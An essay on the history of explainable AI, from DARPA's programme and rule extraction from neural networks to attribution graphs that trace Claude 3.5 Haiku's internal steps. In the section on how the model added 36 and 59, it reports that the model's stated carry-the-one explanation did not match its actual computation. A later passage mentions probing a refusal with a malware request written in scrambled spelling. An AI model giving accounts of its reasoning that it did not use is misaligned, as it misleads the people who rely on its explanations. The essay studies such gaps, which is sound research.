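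LIME and this simple kind of map depend only on how outputs vary with inputs, so two networks that always give the same outputs for the same inputs will have the same map, however different their internal steps. They will also have the same LIME formula if LIME tries the same copies. Debrief also worked by altering inputs, but its user could ask about an intermediate belief, such as the one about the rules of engagement, and so work backwards through the decision. A network has no named beliefs to ask about, but one DARPA team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, tried to supply some. Gunning and Aha report that the team's software looked for a network's internal representation of concepts that users had defined, then added or removed those concepts to measure their effect.

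Some more elaborate saliency maps do not even identify the inputs that mattered. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting nearest the output. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a map of what a network relied on should have changed drastically. Maps from the simple method did change, but those from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same even after the higher layers were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training. The outline of a bird in such a map came largely from the photograph, but people found the maps plausible because a neat outline looks like good evidence that the network recognised the bird.

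LIME and saliency maps remain in use in 2025 and 2026, especially for images and tables of data. They can reveal that a network relies on something irrelevant, but researchers who want to know its intermediate steps have turned to other methods. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) notes that the most popular explanation methods often lack rigorous guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's 2025 definition of faithfulness compares an explanation with a network layer by layer, which can't be done with LIME because its formula has no layers.

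### What people did with the explanations

DARPA's programme produced far more evidence about users than the expert-system researchers had. About 12,700 people took part in its studies, some 10,800 of them working unsupervised, for example through an online marketplace for small jobs. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from the programme's final year, listed the main findings:

- People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that did not.
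- Explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The effort of interpreting an explanation could make people perform worse.
- Being able to give a system advice raised trust significantly more than explanations alone.

The slides do not give effect sizes, and the studies covered many different tasks, so the list is only a guide. The first two findings are also relevant to Teach and Shortliffe's questionnaire, because people can like an explanation that does not improve their work.

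In another study, radiologists saw a program's decisions about collapsed lungs, along with example images chosen to teach them how the program reached those decisions. They became better at predicting the program's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition. Being able to predict the answer is useful to someone deciding when to rely on the program, but it doesn't show whether the answer is right.

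The programme also found some evidence against the expected trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A Berkeley team used techniques designed for explanation to check whether an image classifier was relying on the same sort of evidence as it had in training. Turek reported that this raised accuracy on a set of bird pictures from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent, with smaller gains on dogs and aircraft.

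### What the new field took from the old

In its 2016 call, DARPA acknowledged the earlier work in a sentence citing five publications, including papers on MYCIN, Explainable Expert Systems, Debrief and Full Spectrum Command. It did not cite Clancey. DARPA explained that the early systems could produce a trace but failed because they were expensive and brittle, without mentioning that their explanations had also disappointed people. Every technical paper it offered as a promising direction for explainable models dated from 2010 or later.

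The programme soon filled in some of this history. Its psychology team included Clancey, and *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) has a long section on expert systems and tutoring programs. That year Gunning and Aha added a reason to DARPA's account of why the early systems fell short, namely that summarising a system's inner workings does not give users a sufficient explanation. Clancey and Swartout had both made that point in 1981.

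Charles River Analytics concluded from its part in the programme that explanations must be highly tailored to their setting, much as Kass and Finin had argued in 1988. It also found that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas of how an AI system worked, which were often hard to correct.

The lesson about testing has been the slowest to spread. Mueller and colleagues urged researchers to report their experiments in as much detail as psychologists do, including who took part and what the control group did. Many researchers outside the programme ran no such experiments. Ashley Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2025 that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI described a study with people. One of the team called such validation something "the field is not taking seriously enough".

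## Reading rules out of neural networks

Long before DARPA's programme, some researchers tried to build programs that learned from examples but still showed users readable rules. Their main motive was to reduce the expense of building expert systems, which required someone to interview specialists, turn their answers into rules and correct those rules on case after case. Developers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. In a 1985 patent application, *Matrix controlled expert system producible from examples*, Stephen Gallant described writing and perfecting the rules as the most expensive and difficult part of the work, and noted that experts often struggle to express their knowledge as rules.

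Rules were also difficult to maintain. MYCIN's soon went out of date, and people who had not written them found them hard to change. Examples were often easier to get. A hospital has records of symptoms and diagnoses even if its physicians cannot explain how they made the diagnoses. A neural network could learn from such records, but it had no rules to display. MACIE, KBANN and TREPAN, three systems of the 1980s and 1990s, were attempts to combine learning from examples with rules that people could read.

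### MACIE: a rule made on request

MACIE, short for Matrix Controlled Inference Engine, was an expert system with a neural network as its knowledge base. Each fact had the value +1 if true, −1 if false and 0 if unknown. Each unit added up the weighted values and a constant. The unit's conclusion was true if the total was above zero and false if it was below.

MACIE could reach a conclusion before it had all the facts. It compared the size of the total so far with the combined size of the weights on the unknown facts. If the total was larger, no further answers could reverse its sign, so the conclusion was settled. Otherwise, MACIE picked the conclusion that seemed closest to settled and asked about the unknown fact with the largest weight. If that fact was the output of another unit, MACIE worked back to something the user could answer. This resembled MYCIN's backward chaining but used no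 rules.

The same comparison produced explanations. Suppose a made-up unit decides whether a jar needs a pressure canner. Its constant is zero and all four facts are true:

| Fact | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The food is a vegetable | +1 | 4 | +4 |
| The jar will stand at room temperature | +1 | 3 | +3 |
| The food is pickled in vinegar | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| The jar is large | +1 | 1 | +1 |

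The total is 6, so the unit recommends a pressure canner. To explain this, MACIE starts with the largest supporting contribution, 4. That alone is not enough, because the other three weights could total 6 against it. Adding the next largest gives 4 + 3 = 7, and the remaining weights total only 2 + 1 = 3. Neither the vinegar nor the size of the jar can change the answer, so MACIE stops and prints a rule: if the food is a vegetable and the jar will stand at room temperature, then use a pressure canner.

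Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, found it amusing that MACIE justified its conclusions with if-then rules when its knowledge base contained none. The printed rule holds for this unit in every case it covers, but the unit added up all four contributions and never applied a rule, so the rule is not a trace. The rule also doesn't justify the advice, which is unnecessary because vinegar makes beans acidic enough to can in boiling water. The rule omits the vinegar, the one fact that might have alerted the cook.

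Two more rules cover the remaining cases in which this unit recommends a pressure canner. One applies to unpickled vegetables, and the other to large jars of unpickled food kept at room temperature. The three rules describe the unit's recommendations completely, but they use seven conditions to express what the unit encodes in four weights.

MACIE could also have intermediate units between the facts and the final conclusions. In the patent's example of fictional diseases, these units stood for "inflamed plethorus" and "poblanocosis". The developer chose the names, and the training examples could include the correct value for each, so users could understand a rule that mentioned one of them. In most networks, nobody assigns meanings to the intermediate units.

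Gallant tried the method on an imaginary company that made lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. The network had to identify one of eight faults, or normal operation, from eight gauges, each wrong 5 to 25 per cent of the time. Training took about a minute. The network then scored about 810 out of 1,000 on test examples that gave extra weight to important faults, whereas always answering "normal" would have scored 513. It could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, if the other readings fitted the pattern. Gallant doubted that anyone could have built an equally good expert system by hand.

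He gave no fidelity score or rule count for this network. MACIE worked out each rule from the weights when a user asked for it, so there was no separate rule set to compare with the network.

### KBANN: from rules to a network and back

Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin kept the experts' rules and used training to correct them. Their system, KBANN (Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Network), turned the rules into a network. It created a unit for each conclusion, linked that unit to the conditions for the conclusion, and set the weights so that the untrained network gave the same answers as the rules. Training on examples then adjusted the weights, and another program turned the trained network back into rules.

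The goal was accuracy more than explanation. Looking back, Mooney and Shavlik (2021) wrote that researchers in this field mainly wanted more accurate results than they could get from either hand-engineered knowledge or training examples alone.

The program that extracted the rules grouped conditions with similar weights, replaced each weight with its group's average, and removed groups that made no difference to the unit's output. Suppose five conditions each end up with a weight of 2, and the unit switches on when the weights of the true conditions total more than 5. The unit then follows the rule "if at least 3 of these 5 conditions are true", which is called an M-of-N rule. Without the phrase "at least 3 of", it would take ten rules to list every combination of three.

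Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts copying a gene, and on finding splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. On new examples of promoters, the extracted rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly better than rules from other methods. On splice junctions they did slightly better than the networks, though the difference was not statistically significant.

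The rules probably beat the networks because extraction removed accidental details that the networks had picked up from their training examples. When Towell and Shavlik changed the training so that the networks picked up fewer of these details, an earlier advantage of the promoter rules disappeared. Removing the details gives better rules about DNA, but the rules then omit part of what the network learned, which makes them less useful for understanding the network.

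The rules gave the same answer as the network on 99 per cent of the training examples for promoters and 93 per cent for splice junctions. But when the network was wrong, they agreed with it only 10 per cent of the time for promoters and 31 per cent for splice junctions. These two lower figures rest on few cases, because the networks made few mistakes on the training examples. Even so, the rules would seldom have helped a programmer find out why the network had made a mistake, because they usually gave a different answer.

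The extracted rules were easier to read than the network, but not easy. The promoter network had about 3,000 links and yielded nine rules. Under one of them, a stretch of DNA qualifies if this sum is greater than 10:

3.8 × matches with pattern A + 3.0 × matches with pattern B − 3.0 × matches with pattern C

An older method called SUBSET listed combinations of conditions that were enough to switch each unit on. Its rules were simpler, but it produced 322 of them for promoters, with 1,582 conditions in all, and 364 for splice junctions.

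Towell and Shavlik still learned something about biology from the nine rules. The experts' original rules had included several about the physical shape of the DNA, but the trained network did not use them. Other learning methods also made little use of these rules, so Towell and Shavlik concluded that the shape mattered less than the experts' theory suggested.

### TREPAN: questioning the network from outside

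KBANN's method needed a network with a suitable structure. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, a program that could work with any network because it did not examine the network's internal structure. TREPAN builds a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of tests. Unlike LIME's formula, the tree is a surrogate model for the whole network.

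TREPAN first runs the network on the training examples and records its outputs. It then looks for the question that best separates cases with different outputs. A question may take the M-of-N form, such as whether at least two of three symptoms are present. Each answer leads to a new branch, where TREPAN looks for another question.

In ordinary tree-building, the number of examples shrinks with every question, so the later questions rest on little evidence. TREPAN avoids this by making up new cases that fit the branch and asking the network to classify them. In the published tests, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question. It picks the next branch to extend by calculating

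share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity there)

TREPAN chooses which branch of its tree to extend next by multiplying the share of cases that reach each branch by one minus the branch's fidelity, which is the share of those cases where the tree agrees with the network. If 40 per cent of cases reach one branch and fidelity there is 0.9, the result is 0.04. If 10 per cent reach another and fidelity is 0.5, the result is 0.05, so TREPAN extends the second branch first.

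Craven and Shavlik tested the program on four tasks: diagnosing heart disease, recognising promoters, finding the parts of DNA that code for proteins, and predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. The smallest data set had 303 examples and the largest 20,000. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learned trees directly from the examples. The sizes are average numbers of questions per tree:

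| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN size | C4.5 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

TREPAN's trees were less accurate than the networks but more accurate than C4.5's on every task, and the improvement over C4.5 was significant on every task except promoters. They were also smaller than C4.5's, partly because Craven and Shavlik limited each tree to 15 questions. Craven and Shavlik used only the size of the trees to judge how understandable they were, and did not test whether people understood them.

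These scores are little evidence of how the networks worked. The tree for heart disease agreed with the network on 94 per cent of patients, but it applied its tests in sequence, while the network combined all its inputs at once through up to 40 intermediate units. Craven and Shavlik pointed out that TREPAN could also extract trees from a nearest-neighbour classifier, a program that copies its answer from the stored cases most like the new one instead of computing it from weights. If such a program gave the same outputs as the network, TREPAN could produce the same tree for both.

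TREPAN's approach remained in use for a long time. Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues (2021) found in *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* that explanations of neural networks often take the form of surrogate models. Researchers typically judge these models by their accuracy and fidelity, neither of which would distinguish the network from the nearest-neighbour program.

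Other researchers continued to extract rules by examining the inside of the network. In *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik reported that existing methods of this kind either handled only a single layer or became impractically slow on large networks or data sets. They offered a faster method, ECLAIRE, which produces rules that approximate the network's decisions.

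In 2026, researchers are still extracting rules from small classifiers, and the initial rule sets still tend to be long and repetitive. A recent approach removes rules that contribute little and builds a new network from the rest. Users can see the rules the new network follows, but it replaces the original network without explaining it.

### Is complete recovery too hard?

All three systems left something out, which might be a fault of the methods or a sign that nobody can turn a large network fully into rules. One argument for the second view is that rules are hard to check. MACIE's comparison of weights is enough to check a rule for a single unit. But in a network with several layers, a condition can have one effect through one unit and the opposite effect through another, so checking a rule may require considering combinations of inputs. A network with 100 true-or-false inputs has more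 than 10³⁰ such combinations.

No known shortcut works for every network. A programmer can build a network whose units act as "and", "or" and "not", so that it outputs "true" only when its inputs solve a particular logic puzzle. Confirming the rule "this network never outputs true" then means proving that the puzzle has no solution. Computer scientists call problems at least this hard NP-hard, and they know of no method that solves all of them quickly. Craven and Shavlik restricted the questions in TREPAN's trees partly to avoid having to solve such puzzles when making up cases.

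This result concerns the worst case. Networks trained on heart disease or DNA data may not contain such puzzles, and fast methods may still find approximate rules, as ECLAIRE does. The result also concerns the time needed to find or check the rules, not whether they exist.

### The complexity gap

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) makes a second argument, which puts a limit on the explanation itself. It treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. The paper measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

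His complexity gap theorem holds that if K(g) is less than K(f), then g must differ from f on at least one input. If g gave the same output as f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no greater than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is correct, but it sets no limit based on the number of weights in a network. The network described earlier that recommended a pressure canner whenever the pH was above 4.6 could have had a million weights. Its outputs would still follow a one-line rule, so K(f) would be tiny and a short, perfect explanation would exist. No program can calculate K for every function, so researchers generally cannot use the theorem to find out whether a particular network has such a rule.

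Rao also derives limits for functions whose output changes only gradually with their inputs. The complexity of explaining such a function can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, a table that divides each input into ten ranges needs 100 entries for two inputs and ten billion for ten. Explanations that cover only one region can be much simpler, which is consistent with MACIE's ability to explain one decision with a two-condition rule.

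If K(f), the length of the shortest program for the model, is enormous, as it may well be for a language model, the theorem rules out a short, perfect explanation. It does not rule out one as long as that program. Rao counts a function as interpretable only if its complexity is below some threshold that represents human mental capacity. This definition excludes a long rule set even if people could look up and understand the rules that applied to a case, as MYCIN's users could. He also argues that no regulator can have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret and negligible error all at once, but this conclusion depends on the same definition.

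His measure of error compares only outputs, so the theorem is about fidelity, not faithfulness. It does not apply to a trace of one decision, because such a trace can be faithful without predicting the system's output on any other input.

### Would a full set of rules be an expert system?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws a stronger conclusion from the history of expert systems. "LLMs" are large language models. In outline, the argument is:

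1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model. Then some set of readable rules would describe its behaviour on every input.
2. Such a rule set would be equivalent to an expert system.
3. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
4. The rule set therefore cannot cover everything the model does, which contradicts the first step.

Cheng concludes that the abilities that make language models valuable are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture.

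The evidence for the third step is that the expert systems people built over several decades were weaker. Those systems contained only the rules that specialists could state in interviews and that programmers had time to enter. The argument depends on the much broader claim that any set of readable rules would be weaker, even one that included rules nobody has found yet.

For heart disease, a neural network was 84.5 per cent accurate, while the decision trees produced by C4.5 were 71.0 per cent accurate. TREPAN found smaller trees by querying the network, and these were 81.8 per cent accurate. C4.5's trees were weaker because of how they were found, and not simply because they were trees. The failure of earlier rule sets is therefore poor evidence that no rule set could match a language model, though this small example does not show that one could.

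The argument also depends on whether "readable" refers to a whole rule set or to individual rules, which Towell and Shavlik assessed separately. SUBSET produced 322 rules, too many for most people to take in, although each was short. KBANN's nine rules made a manageable set, but each was hard to interpret.

If a rule set counts as readable when each of its rules is readable, then in a sense a complete readable rule set for a language model already exists. The model runs on a digital computer, so a programmer could write out its arithmetic as a very long list of simple instructions, such as "if this total is negative, replace it with zero". This list would be exactly as capable as the model, so the third step would be false. Cheng could reply that readable rules must use terms that mean something to people, such as "low in acid". That is reasonable, but the history of expert systems does not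 show whether a language model's computation can be described in such terms.

If "readable" applies to the whole set, the rules must be few enough for a person to grasp together. A rule set that small probably could not match a language model. This would mean that nobody can hold an entire language model in mind at once, which is also true of a country's tax law, but it would not rule out explaining particular abilities of the model.

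Cheng also argues that a language model could not explain itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently complex formal system from fully describing itself. But the theorem limits what such a system can prove, and doesn't stop a program from printing its own code. Cheng accepts that partial explanations of networks are useful for science and safety, and objects only to pursuing a complete one.

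### Knowledge that experts cannot state

An older idea underlies this argument and does not depend on how well expert systems performed. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we know more than we can tell", and philosophers call the knowledge we cannot put into words tacit. The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck fits this idea well, as does Clancey's experience with physicians who could not justify rules they followed every day.

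Polanyi's remark is about what people can say about their own skills. Someone else might still be able to work out the rules by studying what they do. Cheng reports that the sociologist Harry Collins thought this was possible for riding a bicycle. Physicists can explain how a rider stays upright, but nobody can do the calculations fast enough to use them while riding.

Cheng believes the obstacle is more basic, and illustrates it with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese text *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the knife depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke. Because these quantities vary continuously and affect one another, no list of separate if-then rules, however long, could capture the skill.

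A list of cases may be a poor way to describe Cook Ding, but rules can also contain formulas. The expression 0.6 × pH − 0.1 × temperature uses a few symbols to cover every pH and temperature, and equations can also describe quantities that affect one another. One of KBANN's rules was a weighted sum. Such rules may be hard to understand, but they can be written even though symbols are discrete and quantities are continuous.

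In 1988, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky made the more careful claim that intuition works like a network in which each unit's activity depends on that of the others. According to Cheng, this means that no complete description of intuition exists at the level of symbols, where an expert would talk about acids and vegetables. An exact description could still exist at the level of units and weights, and rules about concepts could approximate it.

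This would explain why KBANN's rules and TREPAN's trees matched their networks on most cases but not all. But the evidence is weak, because both methods simplified the networks on purpose, and a less drastic simplification might have matched them better. Smolensky's claim also leaves open how good an approximation can be. For a language model, researchers can investigate this only by looking for concepts among its internal values and testing whether changing those values alters the output as expected.

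## Attribution graphs: tracing a language model's internal steps

Most of a neural network's individual units, or neurons, don't stand for a single concept. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, give the example of a neuron that represents both "Japan" and "sadness". If each neuron stood for one concept, such as "Texas" or "capital", a log of active neurons would read much like MYCIN's history tree.

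The likely cause is superposition. A network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. Suppose a tiny network has two neurons and three concepts. Neuron 1 alone stands for Texas, neuron 2 alone for vinegar, and both together for sonnets. This works as long as few texts are about both Texas and vinegar. But the log entry "neuron 1 was active" could mean Texas or sonnets, so nobody can check it the way they could check "the food is low in acid".

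### Building a readable replacement

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, described a way around this problem in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each layer of such a model has two main parts. Attention carries information from earlier words to later ones. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) contains the neurons and processes the information at each word. Both parts add their results to a running total for that word, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

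The researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. Its units are called features. There are far more of them than there are neurons, and the training penalises activity, so only a few are active at a time. This lets many features stand for a single recognisable concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. For layer k, the transcoder calculates

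a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) · x(k))

ŷ(k) = D(1,k) · a(1) + D(2,k) · a(2) + … + D(k,k) · a(k)

Here x(k) is the residual stream, E(k) holds the weights for reading it, and a(k) lists how active each feature is. JumpReLU keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. D(j,k) holds the weights that features at layer j use to write to layer k, and ŷ(k) is the transcoder's estimate of the MLP output, y(k). The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active at each word.

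Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested one for an 18-layer research model and found that its most likely next word matched the original's in 50 per cent of cases. They excluded words that the original predicted incorrectly or easily, so the figure would probably be higher on ordinary text. Agreement also depends on the task. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7 per cent agreement for a different small model, tested only on prompts from the tasks under study.

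To match the original model more closely on a single prompt, the researchers build a local replacement model. They record the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on each earlier word, and hold them fixed. They do the same with the factors that keep the numbers in each layer within range. They then add the transcoder's error, y(k) − ŷ(k), at each layer as "error nodes". With these changes, the local model's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would correct the output of even a very bad transcoder.

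### Drawing and pruning the graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model at work on one prompt. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest next words. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is how much the target's input rises for each unit of that activation, leaving out any effect that passes through other features. Because the attention patterns and scaling factors are fixed, these effects simply add up. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, and so contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes 0.6 and an error node 0.4, the total input to "Texas" is 3. MACIE added up contributions in much the same way, but its developer had named the units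 in advance.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so a program prunes it. The program first converts each edge into a share of everything entering its target, ignoring minus signs. In the example, "Dallas" supplies two-thirds of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", that path gives "Dallas" an influence of ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ on "say Austin". To add up the paths of every length, the program calculates

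B = S + S² + S³ + …

where S is the table of shares, S² covers paths of two steps, S³ paths of three, and B is the total influence of each node on every other. It keeps the nodes with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine nodes in ten and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20 per cent.

Hundreds of nodes often remain, and people label and group them by hand. They label each feature after reading texts in which it was active, then merge features that play the same role in the prompt being studied. In a prompt about an acronym, for instance, the researchers merged three features for different uses of the word "digital", because only its first letter mattered. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough.

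### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin".

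A graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", as the graph predicted. They then ran the prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Substituting places that were not US states also worked, but sometimes required stronger activation.

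Debrief ran similar experiments on its simulated pilot, but its programmers already knew which facts the pilot had stored. Lindsey and colleagues had to find the model's representation of "Texas" before they could change it. The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so the swap is good evidence that the original model uses an intermediate step for the state.

### A medical question beside MYCIN's

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model a medical case. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver results. Asked which one other symptom to check for, the model chose visual disturbances, with protein in the urine as its second choice. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition that the prompt had not named.

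In the graph, features for the patient's condition activated features for pre-eclampsia, which activated features for other symptoms of pre-eclampsia. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead generated a question about decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. Features for gallbladder disease had also been active, but more weakly.

MYCIN's first answer to WHY, when it had asked where a patient caught an infection, covers much of the same ground:

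| Element | MYCIN's answer | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the question | To determine the bacterium's category | Researchers infer a connection with pre-eclampsia |
| Facts used | The bacterium is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative | Mainly pregnancy, then blood pressure, with weaker input from the other findings |
| Link from facts to conclusion | Rule 037, which applies to any patient | Edges calculated for this prompt |
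| Strength of the link | 0.8, an expert's estimate | Activation × weight, calculated from the network |
| Rival conclusion | *Pseudomonas*, at 0.1 | Gallbladder and bile duct disorders |
| What the user's reply would change | Whether Rule 037 succeeds | Not included |
| Source of the wording | Phrases written for the parts of rules | Labels people gave to groups of features |
| Medical reason for the link | Not included | Not included |

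The biggest difference is that we know MYCIN asked its question to settle an open clause in a rule. The attribution graph shows that pre-eclampsia features made the words "visual disturbances" more likely, but not whether the model produced them because the answer would help distinguish pre-eclampsia from gallbladder disease.

Lindsey and colleagues had this problem with another case, a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model asked about chest pain, which is an excellent way to tell heart failure from a blocked artery. They could not tell from the graph whether the model asked for that reason, or whether the danger of a blocked artery had played a part. Danger had also affected MYCIN's certainty factors, but MYCIN's researchers could ask the physicians who had supplied them.

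Like MYCIN's answer, the graph gives no justification, such as how pre-eclampsia affects eyesight.

### How the model added 36 and 59

When the model added 36 and 59, its graph contained separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. On one path, a number near 36 plus a number near 60 gave a sum near 92. On the other, a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gave a sum ending in 5, and the two results combined to give 95.

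The features for pairs such as 6 and 9 work like entries in an addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs them because no single feature can detect a sum of 5 directly. A feature adds up its inputs, and the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, taken together, are the same as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two sums both push a feature above its threshold, at least one of the other two must do so as well, so the feature would also respond to a sum of 4 or 6.

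When the model was asked how it got 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the graph contained no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Like a reconstructed explanation from Rex, the reply justifies a correct answer with steps the system did not use.

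Experiments on the original model mostly supported the graph. Suppressing "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the answer was 91.

The 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts that did not look like arithmetic. In one, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the year. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998. In this respect the feature resembles a MYCIN rule, which could apply to any case that fitted.

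### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are therefore selected successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model did.

Attention causes many of the failures. In one multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer back to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on which words the model attended to, and the method takes attention patterns as given. *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, a later Anthropic paper cited in *CLT-Forge* (2026), addresses this gap.

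Error nodes can also hide the important steps, because they have no incoming edges and a path traced back to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues studied a request for malicious software written in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the model's refusal.

A graph also normally leaves out features that stayed inactive. This matters because the model has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. To explain why the model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, researchers have to know that these features were inactive. They found the features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. MYCIN also kept no history of the rules it hadn't tried, but it could search all 500 of its rules for the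 relevant one.

The graphs also become less reliable when they trace effects across more layers. The researchers changed features in both the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the directions of the effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

### Steps that the transcoder skips

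A study listed at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, found a more basic problem. Its researchers built a tiny network by hand, so they knew exactly what steps it took. Given four inputs, each +1 or −1, it calculated

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The first layer computed the two XORs with four neurons, and a single neuron in the second layer computed whether both were true. The researchers then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs.

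The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It learned a lookup table of eight features in the first layer. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the answer directly to the second layer's output. A graph drawn from this transcoder would show the inputs leading to the answer in one step, but cutting the connection between the layers in the actual network stopped it from producing the answer. Ordinary transcoders, which imitate each layer separately, recovered both steps.

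The penalty on activity encourages such shortcuts. For each feature, it is

λ × tanh(c × ‖D‖ × a)

where a is the feature's activation, ‖D‖ is the combined size of all its writing weights, and λ and c are constants that the developers choose. The function tanh rises with its input but levels off at 1. Sizes combine as they do in Pythagoras's theorem, so a feature that writes to four layers with a size of 1 each has a combined size of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four separate features would have a total of 4. It is therefore cheaper for an early feature to write to many layers than for new features to become active at each step.

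This result also reveals a gap in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of faithfulness, which requires an explanation's values to match the network's at every layer. The transcoder's values matched perfectly, but it computed them differently from the network.

For real language models the evidence is weaker, because nobody knows the true steps. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* reports that when cross-layer transcoders were applied to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Ordinary transcoders did not show this imbalance. The two kinds also gave different accounts of how Google's Gemma 2 predicted the word "sell" in a passage from a standard software licence. The cross-layer graph suggested pure memorisation, while the other included general features for lists of present-tense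 verbs. Suppressing those features changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The general features therefore seem to matter, though the researchers acknowledged that the cross-layer account might still be right.

They proposed penalising the writing weights for each layer separately, but one reader who had already tried this on another model saw little improvement in the balance between layers. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes a different way of distributing active features across layers.

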